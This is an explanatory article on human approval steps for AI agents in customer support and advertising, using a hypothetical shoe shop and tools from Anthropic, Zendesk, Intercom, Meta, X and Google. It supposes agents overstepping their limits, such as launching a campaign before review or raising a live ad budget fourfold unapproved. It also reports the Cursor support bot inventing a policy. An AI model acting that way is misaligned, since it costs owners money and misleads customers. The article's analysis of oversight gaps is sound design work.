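# Dividing customer support and marketing work between AI agents that prepare and people who decide

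## What is handed to the agent and what is kept

An AI agent is a system that carries out several steps using software tools. Companies use agents in customer support and marketing to answer complaints, build advertising campaigns and write newsletters. In a common arrangement, the agent prepares the full reply or campaign, and a person decides whether it goes out. Engineers who designed remote-controlled machines worked on a similar division decades ago, and bookkeepers did so long before them, so there are many older ideas to use.

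A hypothetical online shoe shop has one owner and an agent that can access its order records, email service and advertising account. On the same morning, a customer asks for a $120 refund, a new ad campaign needs a budget of $50 a day, and a discount email is due to go to 20,000 subscribers.

Each job splits into preparation, decision and execution. Preparation is everything the agent does before there is an outside effect, including reading, analysing, drafting and configuring. The owner then makes the decision. Execution is the step with the outside effect, such as sending a message or moving money.

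For the refund, the agent finds the order, compares the request with the shop's return policy, and drafts a reply with a refund of $120 filled in. The owner decides whether this customer gets the money. An approved refund then requires both a payment and a reply. Sending the reply without the payment is a separate error, because the shop has promised money it never sent.

The agent looks at past sales, picks an audience, writes the ad text and sets up the campaign, switched off, in the advertising account. The owner decides whether the shop should spend $50 a day on it. Turning the campaign on takes a single switch, but it then keeps running, at a cost of $1,500 over thirty days, without anyone making another decision.

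The email goes to 20,000 inboxes in one send and can't be recalled, though it looks the simplest of the three. The agent drafts the offer and the text, selects the recipients and loads the result into the email service. Before it is sent, the owner decides whether those people should get that offer.

A staged item is a draft, post or campaign that is ready to execute but not yet active. It waits at the approval step until a person, called the reviewer, approves, edits or rejects it. The reviewer is always the owner in the shoe shop, but might be a support worker or a marketing manager in a larger company.

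### The pattern as a product

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sells this arrangement to firms about the size of the shoe shop. It launched the package on 13 May 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants small businesses to use Claude* (2026). In the launch announcement, *Claude for Small Business*, Anthropic says that Claude does the work and the owner approves before anything "sends, posts, or pays".

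At launch, the package connected Claude to Intuit QuickBooks for accounting, PayPal for payments, HubSpot for customer records and marketing, Canva for design, Docusign for contracts, and Google's and Microsoft's office suites. An agent can connect to such services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI systems find and use another service's tools. Anthropic's plugins can include MCP connectors, so an email service, for example, can make "save a draft" and "send" available to the agent as tools.

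The package came with 15 skills, each a set of written instructions for one task, and 15 workflows. A workflow runs one or more skills, and the longer workflows pause between steps for the owner to decide. The largest group listed in Anthropic's *How to install and use the Claude for Small Business plugin* is finance, with five workflows that include payroll planning, the monthly close and tax preparation. Three cover sales and marketing, including a campaign builder. Four cover customers and operations, one of which reads a customer's complaint, looks up the order and drafts a reply. The remaining three write regular briefings on the state of the business.

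The set has since grown. Anthropic's later product page, *Small Business*, gives totals of 43 workflows and 37 connectors. Lau (2026) also counted more than 40 workflows in September in *Claude for small business*, an article for the automation company Zapier. The additions include paying bills, reordering stock and answering new enquiries at night. Every workflow still starts in what Anthropic calls approval mode, but an owner who comes to trust one can let it run on its own schedule.

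The campaign workflow in Anthropic's *Using Claude for your small business* comes closest to the shoe shop's discount email. The owner asks Claude to find last year's weakest month and plan a promotion for it. Claude finds the month from the sales figures and drafts an offer, an audience and a posting calendar. The workflow then stops while the owner decides whether the offer is right and whom it is for. Next, Claude makes the designs, writes the captions and the email, divides the customer list into segments and saves the email as a draft. The workflow stops again, and nothing is posted or sent until the owner approves.

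The owner approves twice. At the first approval, a change takes almost no work because no designs or texts exist yet. By the second, the campaign is complete, and changing the audience means redoing part of it. This is the seller's description of the product's default behavior, and it doesn't show that owners read what they approve.

### Four stages, and who does the selecting

"The agent prepares, the owner decides" is a fair first description, but the word "decides" is a problem, which an older model helps to identify. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) sought an objective basis for deciding which functions of a system to automate, and how far. It divides the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying the decision out. A designer can automate each stage to a different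 degree. The shoe shop's three jobs fit these stages fairly well.

| Stage | $120 refund | $50-a-day campaign | Email to 20,000 subscribers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | The customer's message, the order, the delivery record | Past sales, results of earlier ads | Sales by month, the subscriber list |
| Analysing it | Whether the return falls within the policy | Which shoes and which audiences brought sales | When sales dip, and who tends to buy then |
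| Selecting a decision | Full refund, part refund, exchange or refusal | Audience, ad text, daily amount | Offer, recipients, date |
| Carrying it out | The money moves and the reply goes | The campaign goes live and spends | The email goes out |

The agent does the first two rows and can do the fourth once the owner approves. That seems to leave the third row to the owner, which is roughly what people mean when they say that the human decides.

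But the owner receives the refund as a finished reply with $120 already filled in. The shop could also have offered an exchange, refunded part of the price because the soles show wear, or asked for a photograph first. The agent may have compared these options or never generated them. Either way, most of the selection happened before the owner was asked, and she sees only one answer to accept or reject.

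The email has more of these hidden choices, such as whether the discount is 10% or 25%, and whether it also goes to people who paid full price last week. A staged email settles every such choice, but few of them look like decisions in a finished design. In the ad campaign, the $50 is the one figure the owner will certainly notice, but the choice of audience may matter more.

Parasuraman and colleagues used a ten-level scale of automation for the selecting stage, which *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces to Sheridan and Verplank's work on undersea teleoperation. At the second level, the computer offers a complete set of alternatives. At the third it narrows them to a few, at the fourth it suggests one, and at the fifth it carries out that one if the human approves. An approval step with a single draft is therefore at the fifth level, three above a system that lays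 out all the options, though a vendor could truthfully say that the human decides in both.

The difference matters most when the owner has doubts. She can turn down one of three options and still have two, but if she turns down the only draft an hour before the sale opens, the shop has no email. She is therefore under some pressure to accept a lone draft, even without automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's proposal without enough checking.

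There is still a decent case for the single draft. Suppose the shop's policy grants a full refund on unworn shoes within 30 days, and this pair came back unworn on day 12. Four alternatives would only waste the owner's time, since she made the real decision when she wrote the policy. She can also edit a draft instead of just approving or rejecting it. In Anthropic's payroll workflow, for instance, the owner reads each payment reminder, changes what she wants and then approves it, so she can do part of the selecting herself. But a single draft seems hard to defend for a choice the owner has never made in any form, such as how deep a discount the shop can afford.

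Anthropic's own workflows stop at different stages, which the product's one-line description does not show. The pricing skill mostly stops at analysis. It builds a table of margins and some scenarios with break-even figures, and the owner decides what to charge. The campaign workflow drafts the offer itself, so it goes well into the third stage before its first stop. In the monthly close, Claude matches the books against the payments and lists what does not fit, the owner explains the odd items, and an accountant still reviews the result, as TechInformed pointed out in its account of the launch. With payroll, the owner also keeps the fourth stage. Claude sets up the payroll and the owner submits it, according to Anthropic's current product page, *Claude for small business*.

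The four stages are useful for recording who does what, but much less reliable for predicting how people will behave. In an exchange with Kaber, another researcher, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed with him that models of this family may not describe what operators do in complex systems, and that the models' predictions often don't match real-life observations. The same caution applies to a shoe shop, even though it is very different from a control room. If we know only that the owner formally holds the third stage, we know little about whether she will catch a wrong refund.

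### The owner's role

A newer scale, in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), has five levels, each named after the role that remains for the user. The paper defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its designers meant it to operate without user involvement.

An operator does the planning and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares both planning and work with it, and can take over at any time. A consultant gives preferences and direction while the agent leads. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck, lacks a password or needs a signature on a consequential action. An observer can watch, and can switch the agent off, but has no other control. (The words need care. In an earlier scale by Morris and colleagues, which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) lists alongside this one, the "consultant" is the AI.)

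Feng and colleagues insist that the level is a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. A designer can make a very capable agent ask before every action, or let a weak one run unsupervised on a simple task. The shoe shop's owner could use the same model in any of the five roles.

They illustrate the difference between a consultant and an approver with a hypothetical agent writing a report, and the example applies directly to the single draft. If the user is a consultant, the agent may ask what the report most needs to do. If the user is an approver, the agent has already picked a format and asks the user to confirm it. In the shoe shop, the agent treats the owner as a consultant if it asks, "Whom do you want to reach with this sale, and how much margin can you give up?" and as an approver if it asks, "Send this 20% offer to 20,000 people?"

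By this measure, the approver has the second most hands-off role of the five, even though approval may sound like tight control. Feng and colleagues consider the role ideal for work with many lower-stakes decisions, and would put high-stakes expert work at the operator level. This is advice rather than a finding, since their conceptual essay relies on sketched scenarios and includes no experiment. Their advice suggests that a $120 refund suits the approver's role better than an email to the whole subscriber list.

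A person's role depends on how much happens before the approval button appears, not on whether there is one. Even at the operator level, an agent that suggests an action must wait for the user's approval before carrying it out. In Anthropic's campaign workflow, the owner's role changes within a single run. She is close to a consultant when she reviews the plan, an approver when the finished email awaits her approval, and a collaborator if she opens the design and reworks it herself.

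### The older office rule

Long before AI agents, offices had a rule that the person who prepares a payment may not release it. A clerk enters the supplier's invoice and the amount, and a manager with separate authority sends the money. Accountants call this separation of duties. It guards against theft, because a dishonest clerk needs an accomplice, and against mistakes, because a second person looks at the amount before the money is sent.

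Very small firms could seldom follow the rule because they lacked a second person. Anthropic says that most owners who use its package run businesses with fewer than ten people, and that many work alone. An agent that prepares work for the owner to release gives such a firm something like a clerk. For the shoe shop, this is an improvement over the owner entering refunds with nobody to check them.

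The manager's check works because she can look at the invoice itself, not only the clerk's account of it. For the shoe shop owner's check to work the same way, she has to be able to open the order record, and she has to do so now and then. If she reads only the agent's summary and the agent opened the wrong order, the summary and the refund will still match each other.

Claude's access also differs from a clerk's. In a well-run accounts department, the clerk's login cannot release a payment. Claude works through the accounts the owner connects, and Anthropic stresses that the permissions in each tool carry over. This prevents an employee from using Claude to see anything she could not see without it. But an owner's account can usually both prepare and pay a refund, so her permissions alone do not separate the two duties. Unless she connects an account with narrower rights, the separation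 depends on the approval step.

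## Customer replies and refund requests

A support team can use full review, where a support worker approves each message before it goes to the customer. It can instead use exception review, where the agent talks to the customer itself and waits for a person's approval only at chosen points, such as before a large refund.

Zendesk, which makes help-desk software, sells auto assist, a tool for full review, and separate agents that reply to customers on their own. Auto assist doesn't work on the tickets those agents handle. Zendesk's competitor Intercom also sells an agent that answers customers directly, called Fin, and builds exception review into it.

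### Full review in Zendesk

A ticket is the record of one customer's request and the conversation about it. After each message from the customer, auto assist reads the ticket, including the team's internal notes, and suggests a reply, an action such as checking an order's status, or a macro, which is a saved reply that can also change the ticket's settings. Auto assist can also show instructions that an administrator wrote for tasks it can't do, such as logging a return in a separate stock system. The worker does these tasks by hand and marks them complete.

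Zendesk recommends procedures as the main source for these suggestions. Each procedure describes how the company handles one kind of request, and auto assist chooses the one that fits the message. It also uses relevant help center articles. If it finds neither a procedure nor an article, it uses similar tickets that the team has already solved. An administrator can add other sources, such as web pages or Confluence documents, but auto assist uses those only for the text of a reply. The actions it suggests come only from procedures, except that it may suggest marking any ticket as solved.

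The fallback could cause trouble in a small business. If the shoe shop's owner has never written down her returns policy, auto assist can draw only on her old replies. Perhaps she once refunded a worn pair as a favor to a regular customer. A later draft could present that refund as the shop's normal practice, and she wouldn't know unless she checked what the draft was based on.

An administrator also decides which tickets get suggestions. In tag mode, auto assist makes a suggestion for any ticket with a particular tag, which the help desk can attach automatically by topic or channel. In confidence mode, auto assist scores each suggestion and shows only those that reach a threshold. The score reflects whether the suggestion uses retrieved knowledge, addresses the customer's actual problem, is complete and logical, avoids invented information, and brings the customer closer to a solution. If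 a suggestion scores too low to be shown, the worker can still ask for one.

When both modes are on, tagged tickets get a suggestion regardless of its confidence score. A shop that tags every refund request therefore turns off the confidence filter for refunds, probably without meaning to.

Zendesk announced that an early-access version of confidence mode also learned in real time from how workers treated its suggestions. If approvals count in a suggestion's favor, workers who approve suggestions without reading them will train the filter to show them more like those.

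The suggestion appears in place of the composer, the box where the worker would otherwise write. Zendesk doesn't give a reason for this, but it fits the company's aim of sparing workers the writing on repetitive tickets. So the worker usually sees the draft before she has thought of her own answer. If she has already started typing, auto assist instead shows a banner above the composer and doesn't change her text until she clicks the banner.

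She can approve the suggestion with one click, edit it first, or dismiss it and write her own reply. Whatever she approves goes out under her name. After three dismissals in one conversation, auto assist stops making suggestions there.

According to Zendesk's guide for support workers, a worker can reword a suggested reply but can only accept or remove a suggested action. A refund usually waits for the worker's approval, although an administrator can pre-approve some low-risk actions. Suppose auto assist proposes the $120 refund and a friendly reply announcing it, but the worker notices scuffed soles in the customer's photo and thinks $90 would be fair. She can't edit the refund amount, so she has to remove the action, issue the refund some other way, and remember to correct the amount in the reply.

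A support worker who approves every message may still be unable to check everything she sends. If a suggested macro has an attachment, the customer receives it, but she can't preview it. When Zendesk translates a conversation, she reads the draft in her own language and the customer gets the translation, which she can preview but may not be able to judge. She can look up a draft's source only if she has the right permission and the draft came from a procedure, a public help center article or a similar ticket.

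Auto assist shows no source for drafts that draw on internal articles or outside documents. This can be a problem because an administrator can give it access to restricted internal articles, and Zendesk warns that it may then use them in replies to people who have no access to them. Suppose the shoe shop keeps an internal note allowing an extra 15% off for customers who threaten to leave. A draft could offer the discount to someone who never asked for it, and the worker checking the draft would have no source to open.

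### Exception review in Intercom

Fin's procedures are more like small programs. They combine plain-language instructions, conditions that branch the conversation, and connectors that read or change data in other systems. The team can add a step called "Loop in teammate / agent" (formerly "Ask Teammate"), where Fin pauses until someone answers. Fin sends its messages before and after that step straight to the customer.

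The procedure's conditions determine which refunds a person reviews. In a sample procedure from Intercom's *Practical examples of Fin Procedures*, Fin checks whether the customer is eligible for a refund and asks a person only if the amount is above $500. Fin makes eligible refunds of $500 or less itself and tells the customer to expect the money in 7 to 14 days. A shop that copied the example would pay out the $120 without anyone reviewing it. If the shoe shop's owner wants to see such refunds, she has to lower the limit, say to $100.

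With that limit, Fin looks up the order through a connector, finds that the refund comes to $120, and tells the customer that the shop is reviewing the request. It then puts a card in the owner's inbox. The card shows a question the owner wrote when she built the procedure, with data from the order lookup below it, such as the delivery date and the reason for the return. In *Human in the Loop approvals for Fin Procedures*, Perrott advises writing the question as a briefing for whoever decides.

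The card also has fields for the owner's answer. A true-or-false field for "Approved" and a text field for the reason are enough here. Once she submits them, Fin checks the "Approved" field. If she approved, Fin makes the refund and confirms it to the customer. If she didn't, Fin tells the customer that the shop has declined and can include her reason.

The builder has to add a separate step to read the answer. Without it, Perrott notes, Fin can't refer to the answer later in the procedure. If the builder forgot this step and put the refund right after the approval step, the procedure could presumably wait for the owner, record her "no" and refund the customer anyway. Intercom provides a preview in which the builder plays both the customer and the reviewer and watches what Fin does next. It makes sense to try a "no" there before going live.

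The reviewer doesn't have to work in support. Intercom's *Procedures* (2026), a release note for the step, gives the example of a finance manager who approves a refund from Slack, the workplace chat service. If several people see the request, the first answer counts, so a bookkeeper's approval stands even if the owner refuses a minute later. Intercom also lets a company's other AI agents answer in place of a person, in which case the procedure still pauses but no human approves the request.

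### When nobody answers

Intercom doesn't let a team turn on such a procedure until someone has set a time limit and written the message that Fin sends when the time runs out. Suppose the customer asks for her $120 back at four o'clock on a Friday. The shop closes at five and reopens on Monday at nine, and the owner has set a limit of two hours. The owner is at a trade fair and doesn't see the card.

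At six, Fin tells the customer that it hasn't heard back and is passing the request to the team. It then leaves the conversation and assigns it to whoever the owner chose for such cases. The refund doesn't go out, because Fin doesn't treat silence as approval. But in a one-person shop, the request goes back to the person who didn't answer it, and Fin has told the customer about a handover when nobody is there to take it.

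The owner can instead pause the timer outside office hours. It then restarts on Monday morning, so the customer could wait at least 66 hours from her first message before the time runs out. If she writes over the weekend to ask what is happening, Fin doesn't reply until the reviewer acts or the time runs out.

The card offers one other choice: taking over the conversation. Fin then stops and the owner deals with the customer herself. This suits requests that the fields don't fit. If a customer wants her money back and also says that the shoes injured her, "Approved: true" addresses only the refund.

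The shop's statistics can also leave out waiting time. Many support teams have response-time targets, called service level agreements. In the setup that Perrott recommends, the clock for these targets starts only when a person takes over the conversation from Fin or the time limit expires. Sending the question to a reviewer doesn't start it, and automatic rules about unresponsive colleagues don't run during the review either. A manager who looked only at these figures could miss that customers were waiting a day for a refund decision.

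### What the reviewer sees and what gets past her

| | Full review with auto assist | Exception review with Fin |
|---|---|---|
| What the person sees | The ticket and a draft of every reply | A question and selected data, in chosen cases only |
| What the person controls | The wording, and any action without pre-approval | The answer to the question, but not the message that follows |
| How long the customer waits | Until a worker gets to the ticket, each time | Very briefly for ordinary questions, and until someone answers or time runs out for held ones |
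| What happens if nobody acts | No reply goes out | Fin passes the conversation to the team |
| Errors that can pass unseen | Macro attachments, faulty translations, mistakes in pre-approved actions | Any error in an ordinary reply, wrong refunds below the limit, errors in the message after approval |

A reviewer who approves an action may not control the wording of the message about it. In Perrott's example, a customer wants to move from monthly to yearly billing, and the reviewer gets a card for approving the switch. After she approves it, Fin writes to the customer that the new plan costs $470 a year and saves $118. She never sees that message. If the saving were wrong, the customer would probably be the first to notice.

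A strong argument for exception review is that it saves the reviewer time. Say the shoe shop gets 60 messages a day, and three of them ask for refunds above the limit. Under full review, the owner reads all 60 drafts, which takes an hour at a minute each. Under exception review, she answers only three cards. She could spend five minutes on each, checking the order record and photos, and finish in 15 minutes. The other 57 customers get an answer almost at once, though nobody at the shop has read it.

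Some of those answers will be bad without being false. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) quotes the experience of Melanie Warrick, co-founder of a healthcare startup, with support for Cursor, an AI-powered coding assistant. She said she got the same canned reply several times, probably from an AI, and it never solved her problem. She stopped using the product. A worker asked to approve the same draft for a third time would have had a good chance of noticing the repetition.

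Exception review can also miss requests it should catch, because an approval step applies only to the procedure that contains it. Intercom has an optional setting that lets Fin switch procedures when the customer seems to want something else. Suppose the shop requires approval in its refund procedure but also lets its late-delivery procedure issue refunds. A customer who complains that her shoes came late and don't fit may get a refund through the late-delivery procedure, and the owner would never see an approval card.

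Software can enforce a spending limit by comparing amounts, but the limit can't catch a false statement in a reply, because the statement has no amount to compare.

### The Cursor support bot

In April 2025, Cursor reportedly lost some subscribers over a false statement of this kind. Users had noticed that Cursor logged them out when they switched machines. When one of them asked support about it, an AI bot called "Sam" replied with an invented policy. Its email said that Cursor works with "one device per subscription as a core security feature", as eWeek reported.

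The user posted about the reply on Reddit, where others said they were cancelling. One said he ran ten machines at once and wasn't going to buy ten subscriptions (Fisher, 2025, *A Contact Center Chatbot Invents Company Policies, Now Customers Want Out*). The company issued a correction three hours later, when the story was already spreading. Michael Truell, a co-founder, wrote that there was no such policy and that users were free to use Cursor on multiple machines. He blamed the email on "a front-line AI support bot" and said the company was checking whether a recent security change had caused the logouts (NDTV, 2025, *AI Gone Wild*).

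It isn't clear how many people the bot misinformed, though a New York Times extract in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1039* mentions several customers. It's also unclear how many customers left, since the evidence for cancellations is mostly users saying they were cancelling. Fisher thought the damage to Cursor's reputation might be the greater harm. Such mistakes can also cost money directly. Air Canada had to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about refunds.

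Cursor refunded affected users and began to label support replies written by AI, according to eWeek. Goldman reported that Cassie Kozyrkov, formerly Google's chief decision scientist, had criticised the company for not telling users that Sam was a bot. The labels address that complaint and let customers know when to be suspicious, but they don't stop the bot from inventing another policy.

Exception review would almost certainly have let the email through. If the procedure required approval for refunds, account closures and data deletion, a question about logouts would not have triggered it. A reviewer would have received the first card later, when angry subscribers asked for their money back. The company could have added a rule that the bot must ask before it tells a customer about a restriction. But the bot would have had to recognise that it was describing a restriction, and Sam's sentence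 looks like a routine explanation.

Testing would have helped only somewhat. A builder can try both branches of a refund decision before launch, but open questions are harder to test because the bot can give a sound answer in a test and invent one when a customer asks the same question. eWeek reported that Marcus Merrell of Sauce Labs, an app-testing firm, named these "non-deterministic results" and hallucination as the bot's two problems.

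Full review would have given Cursor a better chance of catching the invented policy. Auto assist's confidence mode checks for invented information, so it might have held back the draft, unless the ticket had the tag that bypasses the score. If the draft had appeared, a support worker would have read it before the customer did and could have asked where the policy was written down.

It is less certain whether she would have asked, because people on Cursor's own forum gave similar answers. In the thread *Auto logout frequently when use in [Maybe] multiple devices*, someone replying as "we", apparently for the company, tells a user that Cursor does work on only one machine at a time, and attributes the logouts to unintended side effects of a recent change. In another thread, *Can a Cursor subscription be used on two devices simultaneously*, someone says that using two devices at once is technically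 possible, but warns that Cursor's system might treat it as abuse and log one of them out.

Both replies let a subscriber use several machines, one at a time, so neither is as strict as Sam's. But a support worker who had learned the rule from answers like these could easily have approved Sam's version as a slightly clumsy wording of it. A reviewer has to know the real policy, or be able to look it up, to catch an invented one, and Cursor's real policy seems to have been rather vague.

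### Requests that companies reserve for people

Under exception review, the company has to decide in advance what counts as an exception. Perrott's uses for Intercom's approval step include refunds and exceptions to the rules, account closures, data deletion, goodwill gestures, escalations from high-value customers, and anything else that company policy requires a person to approve. Zendesk handles refunds similarly, since it normally requires the worker's approval for actions that change data.

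The reasons for holding these requests differ. Deleted data may be impossible to restore, and the person asking for the deletion may not be the account's owner. A goodwill gesture, such as a voucher after a late delivery, is usually cheap and harmless, but no written rule determines whether a particular customer should get one. The same is true of a refund exception, where the company might want to give a refund that its rules don't allow.

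Intercom advises against using the approval step for routine decisions that a condition in the procedure could settle. By that standard, the $120 refund for an unworn pair on day 12 needs no reviewer, because the shop's 30-day policy covers it. A $60 refund on day 34 does need one, if the owner is ever willing to make exceptions. A $100 limit gets both cases wrong, because it would require review for the first refund but not the second. The shop might do better to pay refunds within the policy automatically, up to a generous limit, and send the rest to the owner.

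Perrott's list doesn't mention legal threats or distressed customers, though a careful support team would probably add both. A yes-or-no card doesn't suit these cases. When a customer threatens to sue over an injury, the company may have no action to approve yet, but any sentence in the reply could admit fault or make a promise. Intercom's separate handoff, which gives a person the whole conversation, seems the better choice. Anthropic's *Customer Support*, a plugin that drafts replies for support teams, also prepares briefs for problems that need engineers or product staff, with the context and the effect on the business. A similar brief would give the person taking over the history they need, so an upset customer wouldn't have to explain everything again.

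These requests are also harder for the software to recognise. Fin can check a refund amount with a code condition that compares two numbers. Detecting distress requires a natural-language condition, so the result depends on how Fin interprets the message. "My lawyer will contact you" is easy to recognise, but Fin could more easily miss a customer's mention, halfway through a question about return labels, that the shoes were for her late father. If Fin misses it, she gets the standard reply about return labels without anyone at the shop reviewing it first.

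## Ad campaigns and budgets

When the shoe shop's owner approves a $120 refund, she knows exactly what it will cost. For her new ad campaign, she approves only a budget of $50 a day, and the advertising platform then decides, thousands of times, who sees the ad and what to pay for showing it.

### From brief to live ad

The owner might only ask the agent to advertise the walking shoes for $50 a day. To create the ad, the agent has to fill in many settings she never mentioned. *Introducing Ads CLI* (Holstein, Mayberry and colleagues, 2026) gives a short worked example. Ads CLI is a tool from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and it lets developers and AI agents manage ads by typing commands.

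The first command in the example creates a campaign with sales as its objective and a daily budget of "5000". The tool counts in hundredths of the ad account's currency unit, so this means 50.00. In a dollar account, an agent that typed "50" would set a daily budget of fifty cents, and one that converted dollars to cents twice would set $5,000 a day.

The second command creates an ad set, which holds the audience and the bid. Here the audience is the whole United States and the bid is "500", or $5.00 if the bid uses the same scale. Two more commands create the image, text and link, and attach them to the ad set as an ad. By default, the tool creates everything paused, so the ad can't run until three final commands switch the campaign, the ad set and the ad to active.

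In this example, the campaign's objective is sales, but the ad set tells Meta to optimize for link clicks. Meta would presumably show the ad to people who tend to click, who may not be the people who tend to buy shoes. If every click cost the full $5, the owner's $50 would bring ten visitors a day. She could easily miss the mismatch if she checked only the picture and the budget.

### What the owner should see before activation

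The paused campaign already exists in the ad account, so the owner can check its actual settings there. But the settings page may show $50 a day without the total for the whole campaign, and it won't show where the settings differ from her brief. The agent's request for approval should therefore link to the campaign and include at least the following.

| What the owner sees | Example | Mistake it could reveal |
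|---|---|---|
| Account and currency | The shoe shop's account, US dollars | The agent built the campaign in the wrong account |
| Budget and end date | $50 a day until 30 November, about $1,500 in all | An extra zero, or no end date |
| Goal and bid | Link clicks, up to $5 each | The shop pays for visits when it wants sales |
| Audience | Adults in the US, with an estimated size | The shop doesn't deliver to half of them |
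| The ad and its link | The image and text as customers will see them | A discount that the shop isn't offering |
| Other live campaigns | Two, with budgets of $70 a day together | Total spending is higher than she thought |

The account name matters most to people who manage ads for others. Jon Loomer's *Meta Ads AI Connectors and Claude*, a practitioner's guide to connecting Claude to Meta's ad system, warns that the connection inherits all of the user's access, which can include clients' ad accounts. A freelancer who also runs ads for a bakery could approve a good shoe campaign without noticing that it will be charged to the bakery's account.

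Meta reviews ads before showing them, but this review won't protect the owner's budget. According to Meta's *Best Practices*, a guide for developers dated March 2024, changing an ad's image, text or audience triggers a new review, but changing its bid, budget or schedule doesn't affect its review status. Approval therefore doesn't mean that anyone at Meta has looked at the amount. According to the same guide, an ad that is paused when it enters review stays paused afterward, so approval doesn't start the campaign.

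### Who can switch the campaign on

Holstein and colleagues explain that new items start paused so that nothing goes live "until you are ready". But the same tool can also activate them, with the same kind of update command an agent would use to correct a campaign's name. Meta designed the tool to run with or without a person at the keyboard, so two options, `--no-input` and `--force`, turn off all its prompts.

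The pause prevents one common accident, in which an unfinished campaign starts spending money while the agent is still building it. It protects much less against misunderstandings. If the owner types "launch the walking shoe campaign", she may mean that the agent should prepare it for her review. The agent could reasonably run all seven commands, and the ad would be live before she saw it. To rule this out, the shop needs a control outside the agent's instructions, such as separate credentials that can prepare a campaign but not start it.

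X (formerly Twitter) separates the two steps more clearly. Its MCP server, X Ads MCP, always creates campaigns and line items paused. A line item is roughly X's version of an ad set and holds the budget and schedule. To start a campaign or line item, the agent has to use a separate tool, `activate_campaign` or `activate_line_item`, because it can't do so by editing the status.

Separate creation and activation tools make it easier to add an approval step. The owner's AI software could let the agent use the creation tools freely but require her approval before the agent uses an activation tool. With Meta's command-line tool, the software would have to check whether each update command changes a name or starts an ad.

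X's August documentation listed the tools that activate campaigns under "Writes", together with the tools that create them. A single permission, `ads.write`, covered campaign writes, and the documentation named no separate permission for activation. An agent that can create a campaign on X can therefore apparently start it too, unless the owner's own software prevents this.

X promises only that nothing spends money until someone or something explicitly activates it, and the agent has access to the activation tools. This is less protection than some coverage of the launch suggested. Rijo (2026) wrote in *X Ads MCP gives Grok and Claude Code 23 tools* that every campaign an agent creates stays paused until a person activates it.

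An owner who wants only reports can leave out the `ads.write` permission, and the agent then can't change anything. She may have to do this deliberately, because Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, requests whatever permissions X's server advertises unless the user narrows them in a settings file. If she skips that step, she may also give the agent the right to start campaigns.

### Google's two approaches

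Google Ads, Google's advertising service, includes an assistant. *Google's AI advisors* (Taylor, 2025) announced it as Ads Advisor, and it is apparently the same assistant that Google now calls Ask Advisor, which is still in beta. The owner might ask it how to prepare her campaign for a seasonal sale. It could suggest extra links under the ad, and it makes the change directly in her account after she reviews and approves it.

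In a later post about new safety features, Google repeated that Ads Advisor will ask for approval before it acts in an account. Unlike creating campaigns as paused, this also lets the owner approve changes to campaigns that are already running. But she has no paused version to come back to later, so a change to a live campaign goes live when she approves it. Google also makes her responsible for checking that the suggestions she accepts are accurate and relevant.

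Search Engine Journal's *What Happens To PPC When You Stop Managing Google Ads* calls built-in assistants "safe by construction". Its author, who owns a company with a similar assistant, argues that they can only use controls the interface already has, and that their changes appear in the usual change log. That is a good reason to think they won't invent actions, but it doesn't help much with wrong amounts, since an assistant can still enter $500 instead of $50 in the budget field.

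Google also publishes an MCP server, which connects outside agents such as Claude to Google Ads. It launched in October 2025 with two tools and could only read data, according to PPC Land, an advertising trade publication. A year later, Google's guide listed three tools and still described the server as "Read-only (current release)". An agent could report that the walking shoes sold badly last week, but it couldn't change the campaign through this server.

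On 2 November 2026, version 0.0.6 of the Google Ads MCP server added four tools that let an AI agent change labels and assets, which are parts of ads such as images and headlines. The agent still can't change budgets through the server. Rijo (2026) reported in *Google Ads MCP server gains 4 write tools, still can't change budgets* that the tools are switched on by default, although Google's guide still calls the server read-only.

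Google's recommended setup runs the server straight from its public code repository, and PPC Land noted that users get the current code without updating it themselves. An owner who connected a read-only server in October could therefore have an agent with editing tools in November without changing anything. X's server also grew, from 23 tools in August to 74 in late October. Anyone who relies on a list of what an agent can do has to recheck it from time to time.

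| | New campaign | How it starts spending | Budget of a live campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's command-line tool | Paused by default | A person or agent sets it to active with the same tool | The agent can edit it |
| X Ads MCP | Always paused | A person or agent uses an activation tool | The agent can edit it, apparently with the same write permission |
| Google's Ask Advisor | The assistant suggests ideas and parts of ads | The owner approves the change | The owner approves any change the assistant makes |
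| Google Ads MCP server, November 2026 | The agent can't create one | The agent can't start one | The agent can't change it |

### Changing a live budget on Meta

Creating campaigns in a paused state leaves a large gap because it doesn't cover changes to campaigns that are already active. Suppose the owner has checked the walking shoe campaign and activated it at $50 a day. A week later, the agent notices good results and raises the budget to $200 a day. The shop can now spend up to four times what she approved, without a pause for her to review the increase.

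Meta's MCP server makes this a practical question because outside agents can use it to create and edit campaigns. Meta allowed this from the server's launch in April 2026, whereas Google and Amazon started with read-only servers, as Rijo pointed out in his article on X.

Trade writers disagree about how much confirmation Meta requires. Nico (2026), in *How to Set Up the Meta Ads MCP in 3 Steps*, a guide on a software vendor's blog, warned in May that an agent gets full write access with no undo, draft mode or confirmation screen. Loomer reported that new campaigns start paused, which is a kind of draft mode. He also wrote that Claude can change budgets and activate ads on request, but said in the same guide that users would need to activate new campaigns in Ads Manager, Meta's own interface.

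Some of the disagreement may come from the AI software people were using. A program such as Claude or ChatGPT can ask its user for confirmation before it calls a tool, regardless of what Meta requires. One advertiser might therefore see a confirmation request that another doesn't, and neither could tell from the screen alone what Meta's server would have allowed.

Meta has since given advertisers a way to limit what an agent can do in a particular ad account or product catalog. *Meta's ads MCP server is now available for developers* (Levitan and Patel, 2026) describes rules an owner can set, for instance to let the agent read performance data but not change budgets, campaigns or ads. The post, which Meta published in July and updated in September, also suggests starting an account in a "read-only or approval-required posture" and allowing more as confidence grows.

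The owner can forbid budget changes, and she can apparently have Meta require approval for at least some actions. Levitan and Patel leave the list of rule types to a separate best-practices guide and don't say whether raising a live budget requires approval when nobody has set a rule. On a page about its MCP servers in general, Meta warns that an agent can directly call anything its permissions allow. Until Meta states otherwise, it is safer to assume that a budget change takes effect at once. The owner could test her own setup by asking the agent to raise a small campaign's budget by one dollar and seeing whether anything stops the change.

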